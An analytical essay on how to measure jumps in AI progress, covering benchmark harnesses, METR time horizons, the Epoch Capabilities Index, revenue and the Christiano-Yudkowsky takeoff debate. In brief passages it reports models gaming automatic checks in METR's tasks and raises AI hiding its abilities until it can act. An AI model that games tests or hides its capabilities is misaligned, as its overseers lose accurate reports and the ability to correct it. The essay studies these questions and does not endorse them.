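Opus 5 is a stronger candidate for a jump. With its release, the top score rose from 7.78% to 30.16% in 15 days. That was about ten months ahead of the March to 9 July trend if the trend is extrapolated in percentage points, and six and a half weeks ahead if it is extrapolated in log-odds. Even this comparison depends on how ARC Prize ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of these figures is close to the ten years that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity, and none could have been, because at the linear rate from March to July, the 70 points that remained after Opus 5 would have taken less than ten months to gain. A threshold in years suits ships and bridges, but on a test like this a researcher would do better to compare the gain with the usual time between records.

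### The software around the model

A test also measures the harness, the software that feeds the model each problem, manages its memory and carries out its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI changed the harness. In the official test, the model lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again each time. The official harness also deleted the oldest moves when the record of a game grew too long. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it.

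That gain is 1.40 in log-odds, slightly more than the 1.36 difference between Opus 5 and Astra. The comparison is rough because the public games are easier than the private ones used for the record. Still, two software changes improved a score about as much as the model that set the September record did.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported ARC Prize's reply that a standard set-up without special features from each provider keeps the comparison fair. The dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, some of the jump on 24 July came from the difference between the two interfaces.

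ARC Prize had good reasons to be strict about harnesses. When it hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games, Opus 4.6's score went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. The harness for the first game contained human insight into how to play it, so the high score mostly measured the researchers' work.

OpenAI's two settings are not tied to any particular game, which makes them harder to dismiss. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own system for preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter.

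Compared with the earlier Standard scores in log-odds, the 99.9% comes about 170 days early. That comparison mixes two harnesses, and Astra reached 96.7% on the Provider Adapter even with reasoning turned off, far above its best Standard score. The estimate is also very sensitive to small differences in the score. Astra's 98.6% on the Provider Adapter at the "max" setting would be only 97 days early, so a difference of 1.3 points changes the estimate by more than two months.

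This kind of mistake spread widely after the launch. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, still a large gain for eight weeks.

The Provider Adapter is a fair choice for measuring what customers can do with Astra. But to judge whether Astra's 99.9% was a jump, ARC Prize would need scores for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same private games with equivalent software, and the published trend doesn't include any.

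### At the top of the scale

By November 2026 the leading models were scoring at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November and GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on 17 November. The same list puts Astra at 99.95%, close to its Provider Adapter score, so a graph of the column would join scores from two harnesses with one line.

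A score of 100% has no finite log-odds because there are no failures, so the formula fails there as it does when a trend starts at 0%. Percentage points still give an answer, but only a lower limit, because the researcher can't know how much more the model would have gained on a harder test.

Saturation depends on the models, though. In the same month, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 2.55%, so the test can still measure progress among small, cheap systems. The games may also remain useful with another metric. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. The formula gives almost no credit for playing better than a human, but a simple count of actions could keep falling.

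### When the test changes

A long trend is only useful if the test stays the same, and testers often have good reason to change it. Around 1 June, ARC Prize reworded the instructions for ARC-AGI-3 so that they openly invited a model to carry notes forward. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it did not retest the six earlier models because retesting would have cost an estimated $40,000. The 0.50% score from March, which sets the slope of the whole trend, was therefore measured under the old instructions.

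FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4, its hardest tier, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced FrontierMath with a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all the tiers. In July 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.93% on the 41 private problems of the corrected version, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98% for Astra in September.

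Mathematical ability clearly improved a lot over that year, but nobody can draw a precise trend through the three scores. A model that correctly solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. In the extreme case where 42% of the official answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old set, and a score of 5% there would correspond to nearly 9% on the corrected set. Part of the later rise would then come from the correction.

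SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software, had a similar problem. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the test's 500 problems, choosing those that models often failed. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test, so a model that repaired everything correctly might have scored only about 84%.

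A hidden ceiling on a test's scores can make a jump look smaller than it is. A rise from 75% to 80% is a gain of 0.29 in log-odds if the maximum is 100%, but 0.94, more than three times as much, if the maximum is really 83.6%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This can inflate scores, because a model can pass a faulty check by reproducing the expected repair from memory.

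The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that something similar happened with its two earlier tests, which used grids of coloured squares coded as numbers. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour for each number without being given the code. The foundation thinks that developers may have trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, intentionally or not. Scores would then rise quickly even if the models lacked the broader reasoning ability that the tests were meant to measure.

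The Public Health Service adjusted its old syphilis figures when the rules for recording deaths changed. Similarly, AI researchers can run several older models on the corrected test. If those models score consistently higher than before, the difference shows how much of the rise in scores came from the correction.

### A test that nobody had finished

Some tests are so hard that the score stays at zero until one model succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which it estimates would take people 20 hours to complete. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

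The share of attempts completed rose from zero to 30%, so the jump can't be expressed in years of earlier progress. However, AISI also recorded how far each attempt got. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps (69%), compared with 16 (50%) for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, which looks much more like an ordinary improvement.

A simple calculation shows how the two descriptions fit together. Suppose all the steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. A model that averages 16 steps must succeed at about 95% of the steps it tries, and should complete roughly one attempt in five. A model that averages 22 succeeds at nearly 98% and should complete a little under half. On these assumptions, Opus 4.6 was already close to finishing the test and had about a 10% chance of failing all ten attempts. More likely, a few steps are much harder than the others and Opus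 4.6 kept getting stuck on them. AISI could check this from its records of where each attempt stopped.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the two models had been equally good and had completed three attempts between them, all three would have been Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time, but later results made luck a poor explanation. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that the gain between versions came without a new model release, so tracking progress by release dates alone can miss part of the trend.

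To calculate a jump, a researcher would need the average number of steps for a series of older models, dated by release. AISI tested several, but it stopped the oldest at 10 million tokens and let the newer ones use up to 100 million. Because models made more progress with more tokens, a fair comparison would use every model's results at 10 million, even though this understates what the newest can do. The result would describe only poorly defended systems, since the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

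### Checks for a test score

A researcher can make a test score much more useful for judging jumps with a few checks:

- Run the previous record holder again whenever the questions, instructions or harness change. ARC Prize's estimate for six models works out to less than $7,000 each, and retesting the last two or three is often enough.
- Give each model the same time, text allowance and number of attempts. On the second ARC-AGI test, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, while the best entry in a contest with tight limits on computing scored 24%.
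- Treat a zero as an upper limit. After no successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and after none in 100, it could be 3%.
- Score the same answers with and without partial credit, and check that a better partial score means more knowledge. If the jump appears only without partial credit, describe it as a jump in finished answers.
- Have experts examine a sample of the failed problems, to find the highest score a perfect model could get.
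- Compare results on published problems with results on new, private ones. A much better score on the published set suggests that the model has seen them.
- Avoid measuring jumps near the ends of the scale. On a test with 41 problems, going from 39 correct to 40 is about seven times as large in log-odds as going from 20 to 21.

Many older scores will fail some of these checks, because nobody kept the answers or the developer has withdrawn the model. As with a first-of-a-kind invention, the researcher can then report only the gain, with the date and conditions of each test.

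## Task length, combined indices and economic output as metrics of AI progress

A score on a single AI test can go from almost zero to the maximum within months, which leaves only a short trend to extrapolate. To get a longer record, researchers have tried broader metrics: the length of the tasks a model can complete, an index that combines many tests, and the revenue or economic output that AI produces. In principle, these can keep rising after any one test is saturated. But the choice of what goes into them can change the size of a jump by months or make it disappear.

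### How METR turns test results into a length of time

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

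METR has about 230 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has a result that a computer can check. METR works out a horizon as follows:

- It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks without reliable times, a researcher estimates the length.
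- It gives each model several attempts at every task, usually six to eight, and scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.
- It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model's chance of success is one half), and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

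Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 32-hour ones.

Task length has an advantage over the tests that nobody could finish, because even weak models can do very short tasks. The horizon therefore doesn't start from zero, and METR's series goes back to models from 2019. METR found that an exponential fitted the early data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

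### The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

For a quantity that doubles regularly, the formula for the size of a jump becomes:

time early = number of doublings × doubling time − time elapsed

METR (2026) introduced the current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. Its table put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. That is 2.25 times as long, or 1.17 doublings. METR's doubling time depends on which models it includes in the trend:

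| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Time the gain should have taken | Opus 4.6 came early by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 104 days | 1 month |
| 2023 | 131 days | 153 days | 3 months |
| 2019 | 196 days | 229 days | 5 months |

The two horizons are not quite comparable, because METR corrected its method after estimating the 320 minutes and before estimating the 11 hours 59 minutes. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explains that its software had been adding a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing the penalty in March 2026 cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

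Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR first estimated Opus 4.6's task length at about 14.5 hours. If the old method is used for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Opus 4.6 was about 2, 4 or 7 months early. The result is about the same if the new method cut the Opus 4.5 figure by the full 20%. Comparing figures from different methods therefore probably makes the jump look smaller than it was.

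The uncertainty in the horizons is larger than these differences. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling, or 89 to 196 days of progress.

A few tasks also had a large effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a small group of machine learning tasks. Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of them and succeeded in a quarter of its attempts at two others, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably genuine. But the jump from Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, almost disappears without the public tasks. Opus 4.6 would be about a month behind the trend since 2024 and 11 days ahead of the trend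 since 2019.

Researchers disagree about how long the faster trend will last. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in August 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically (Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). He concluded that progress was somewhat faster, with no very large jump. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of spending on computing. A researcher who expects that return should judge a new model to be further ahead of the trend than a researcher who expects the faster pace to continue.

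### Success half the time or four times in five

Two models with the same 50% horizon can have very different 80% horizons. If the 50% horizon h is 8 hours, the 80% horizon is two hours when the slope β is 1 and 66 minutes when β is 0.7. So if a model becomes more reliable on short tasks, its 80% horizon may jump while its 50% horizon does not.

A model's 50% time horizon can fall even when its results improve. METR changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success in the results for Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply and fit the results on long tasks better.

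When METR tried other reasonable curves, its estimates of recent 50% horizons fell by up to 35%, and those of 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. The 80% horizon has the advantage of being much further from the longest tasks in the test, and it is closer to the reliability someone needs before leaving a model unsupervised. METR says the two trends are very similar, so a jump that appears in only one is a reason to look at the individual tasks.

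### When models outgrow the longest tasks

None of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 is longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Few tasks are hard enough to show where a model's success rate falls to 50% above that point, so the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve. In May 2026 METR could report only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which gives a minimum for the size of a jump but no best estimate.

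Cheating makes the problem worse, because models sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the task. METR searches for such attempts and has people review them. In June 2026 it estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out and 270 hours if they counted as successes. It did not consider any of these figures robust. If the trend starts at Opus 4.6 and the horizon doubles every 89 days, GPT-5.6 Sol, dated to the end of June, was about five months late on the first estimate, three months early on the second and a little over eight months early on the third.

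In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the step from Opus 4.6 to Astra is 1.74 doublings, which should take about 190 days at that pace. It took 210 days, about three weeks longer, which is close to the trend, though the two models' task lengths come from different sets of tasks.

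### Whether an hour is always the same size

The time horizon counts every doubling as equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by estimating from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

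Leading models crossed that flat stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes. If Fithian is right, the trends that start in 2023 and 2024 include some unusually easy growth, which makes the past rate look faster, and later jumps look smaller, than they would on a scale of real difficulty.

Other errors matter less for jumps. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount cancels out of their ratios. The analysis could not test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, a pattern that might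 distort the doubling time.

Horizons on real work are much shorter. METR says its two-hour tasks resemble what a new employee could do in two hours, and that models do worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks by themselves) completed its own research tasks:

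| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with 3 and 6 hours as the typical lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The horizon doubled roughly every five months, from a much lower level than METR's tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from the same kind of data that the popular charts are badly misleading. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

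OpenAI's figures are also hard to compare over time. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), OpenAI warned that employees may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they handed over harder work, the success rate would understate the progress. METR avoids this by using a fixed list of tasks, but the list leaves out messy work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

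Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines scores from many tests with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model one ability score, and each test a difficulty and a steepness. The expected score is then:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI fits all of these numbers to the known results at once. A model doesn't have to take every test, because the results of models that took both an old test and a new one can be used to estimate how much harder the new one is. The index can therefore continue after a test is saturated. Only differences between scores are meaningful, since adding ten to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

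GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 392 days later. Epoch AI puts the earlier trend at 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, the 17-point gain would have taken 414 to 443 days, so Astra was between three and seven weeks ahead of the trend.

The starting point makes little difference. Measured from OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.3 in December 2024, Astra was between a week early and five weeks late. One point on the index corresponds to about 25 days, so small revisions to the scores could produce a lead of a few weeks.

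This differs greatly from the ARC-AGI-3 results, where a single release could quadruple the top score. Both can be accurate, because the index measures how a model does across many tests.

### Jumps that an average can hide

If an index were a simple average of forty tests, and a new model went from 10% to 90% on one and scored the same on the others, the index would rise by only two points. The ECI weights its tests differently, but it fits one ability score to all of a model's results, so a large gain on a single test has a limited effect.

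Astra seems to have made such a leap in the length of problem it can solve without writing out its reasoning, which most leading models do before they answer. *Think Fast*, which used data up to April 2026, forecast that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes. If it is about 30 minutes, Astra reached that level more than three years ahead of the forecast. The true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved almost all of the test problems, but even 8 minutes would be more than a year early.

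A researcher can look for hidden jumps by comparing a model's result on each test with the result its overall ability predicts. A result far above the prediction suggests a jump in the ability the test measures, or a fault in the test. The comparison can also show weaknesses. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running models.

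Abilities missing from the tests cannot affect the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR's November update included tasks that need judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a model designs a useful one next year, the share of useful tests will rise from zero, and the index will probably have given no warning.

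### One step or a faster trend

Indices can also disagree about whether progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data and found that scores on the company's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* After a year at that rate, Anthropic's models would be 0.9 years ahead of the old trend even if no single model had made a jump.

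Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out that the public models alone would also fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) Under AI Impacts' rules, one step would leave the old trend in place, while several in a row would start a new one. Deciding which happened here depends on data that outsiders don't have, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

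There are reasons to be careful with the 1.9 figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own caveats, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline makes normal growth look like acceleration, as it did with land speed records. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14. A single company's score can also rise faster than the field's while the company catches up with its rivals.

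### World output

Someone who cares about AI's effect on the world might prefer to measure the economy directly. The best-known proposal comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to transform the world gradually. He predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about Christiano's debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, notes that output now takes about 25 years to double.

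Those doublings correspond to yearly growth of about 3% at today's pace, 19% for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. Growth can speed up very quickly and still pass the test. If it went from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 100% in successive years, output would more than double in the four years before the last one, and Christiano would be right. If it went from 3% to 12%, 48% and 192%, output would have grown by only 76% in the four years before the last one, and he would be wrong.

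The test therefore checks whether people would see a period of extraordinary growth before an even more extraordinary one, and so have time to prepare, rather than how far AI is ahead of an old trend. Christiano gave a fast takeoff, with no such warning, about a one in three chance.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks economic output is the wrong metric for doing so. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Output growth is a delayed effect of AI capabilities. The point of no return would also be an effect, but perhaps of different capabilities and with a different delay, so there is no strong reason to expect the two to happen at the same time.

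He gives several ways in which output could lag behind:

- An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be valuable to a political faction long before it was cheap enough to automate ordinary jobs.
- Taking political or military power might take less time than designing new products and building factories for them.
- Governments might keep their best AI secret during a cold war, so that it never reached the market.
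- Persuasive AI might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to manage the risks.

Kokotajlo also notes that European states had taken control of most of the Americas by 1700, when world output still seemed to be following its old path. A critic replied that the metric was too broad, because growth in the leading countries was already unusual. Britain's population, for example, grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, up from 0.14% a year over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better metric than world output, though he thought most of his argument still applied.

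For similar reasons, Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden change, doubts that economic output would give a warning. Governments can delay useful AI, such as self-driving cars, without delaying dangerous AI. A capable AI might also hide its abilities until it could act on them.

Another weakness of economic output as a metric of jumps is its size. Even remarkable growth in AI would barely change it, much as the sulfa drugs barely changed the number of deaths from all causes. Output can also miss gains in quality, as Nordhaus showed with the price of light.

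### The revenue of AI companies

Revenue is more sensitive, and companies have a strong reason to increase it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview reported by Clubic in May 2026 that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold. They therefore roughly tripled in three months. At the planned rate, tripling would have taken almost six months, so Anthropic was nearly three months ahead of its plan. However, this compares growth with a plan, which may have been cautious, rather than with a past trend.

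OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. If it had kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would have reached $40 billion about seven months into 2026. The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in mid-August, almost exactly on trend. At the end of September, Axios reported nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. If both figures were right, OpenAI's revenue grew as much in about six weeks as the trend predicted for more than five months, putting it about four months ahead of trend. It is at least as likely that the two reports used different definitions or that the first was out of date.

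Even accurate revenue figures would be hard to interpret. Revenue can rise because a company raises its prices, wins customers from a rival or gets more computers to serve people who were already waiting. It can stay flat after a real advance if the company keeps the new model for itself, as Anthropic did with the models in METR's assessment. In August 2026 Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Added to the highest figure for OpenAI, that is about 0.1% of world output, so even if the two companies tripled their sales in a year, they would add at most a quarter of a percentage point to world growth.

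### A smooth curve found afterwards

Yudkowsky objects more generally to arguments from smooth trends. He accepts that progress may look gradual in hindsight, when people know which metric to plot, but doubts that it will look gradual at the time on the measures people care about.

Astral Codex Ten describes an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about an improvement on a benchmark, while the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Historians who later worked out how to measure its IQ would find the same rate of progress throughout. Their curve would be correct, but it could not have served as a warning because nobody had it at the time.

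Much of the historical evidence is open to the strong criticism that researchers chose the curves after seeing the data. For example, a double exponential makes progress in telecommunications look smooth, and a hyperbola removes the jumps in the size of warships. Astral Codex Ten notes that a graph of total British output also looks smooth through the Industrial Revolution, but that doesn't mean little changed. Yudkowsky compares advanced AI to the atomic bomb and to the first aeroplane that could fly, where he thinks a missing idea mattered more than the size of earlier attempts.

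His main example is the evolution of humans. Chimpanzees and humans have much in common biologically, yet only humans built cities and spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve abilities that had not been selected for. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful and will take any easy improvement they find. He therefore expects smooth progress on the quantity developers are trying to increase, but accepts that other quantities may jump. This applies the sustained-effort explanation to choosing a metric in advance.

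Yudkowsky is not persuaded, because he thinks human evolution shows that a modest change in design can produce abilities that work in very many areas at once, and that AI developers could come across such a change too. He also argues that trends depend on who does the research, so a doubling time set by human researchers is no longer a guide if AI takes over the research and thinks a million times faster. Christiano answers that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it, so the acceleration itself should be gradual.

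### What naming the metric beforehand would settle

Christiano's four-year test partly answers Yudkowsky's objection because it specifies both the quantity to measure, world output, and the result that would prove the prediction wrong. If output doubled in one year without having doubled over the preceding four, Christiano could not defend the prediction by switching to another metric.

"Usefulness" is much less definite. Revenue, task length and world output are all possible measures of it, and they can give different answers for the same model. To test the claim that usefulness rises smoothly, the two sides would have to write down:

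- which measure they will use, and whose figures
- whether unreleased models count
- which years and which curve define the earlier trend
- how far ahead of that trend a result must be to count as a jump
- what they will do if the test reaches its ceiling or its designers change it

An agreement like this would have prevented most of the arguments over Opus 4.6, which reasonable choices made afterward could place anywhere from a month late to seven months early. It would not settle whether the chosen metric is the one that matters. Kokotajlo could accept that output had risen exactly as Christiano predicted and still think that people had lost control of AI years earlier.

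World output may also distinguish Yudkowsky's view from Christiano's too late to be useful. Yudkowsky expects output to follow its usual path until shortly before everything changes, and Christiano expects the same for now, so ordinary growth in 2027 would be consistent with both views. A better test would use something for which their predictions over the next year or two differ, such as how quickly AI speeds up AI research.

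The forecast for reasoning without written steps comes closest to a fair test. The forecasters named the metric and published their expectations before Astra appeared, and Astra far exceeded them. That is better evidence of a jump than any curve drawn afterwards. But it doesn't refute Christiano, because he would expect jumps in abilities that few people are trying to improve, and developers mostly train and sell models that reason in writing.
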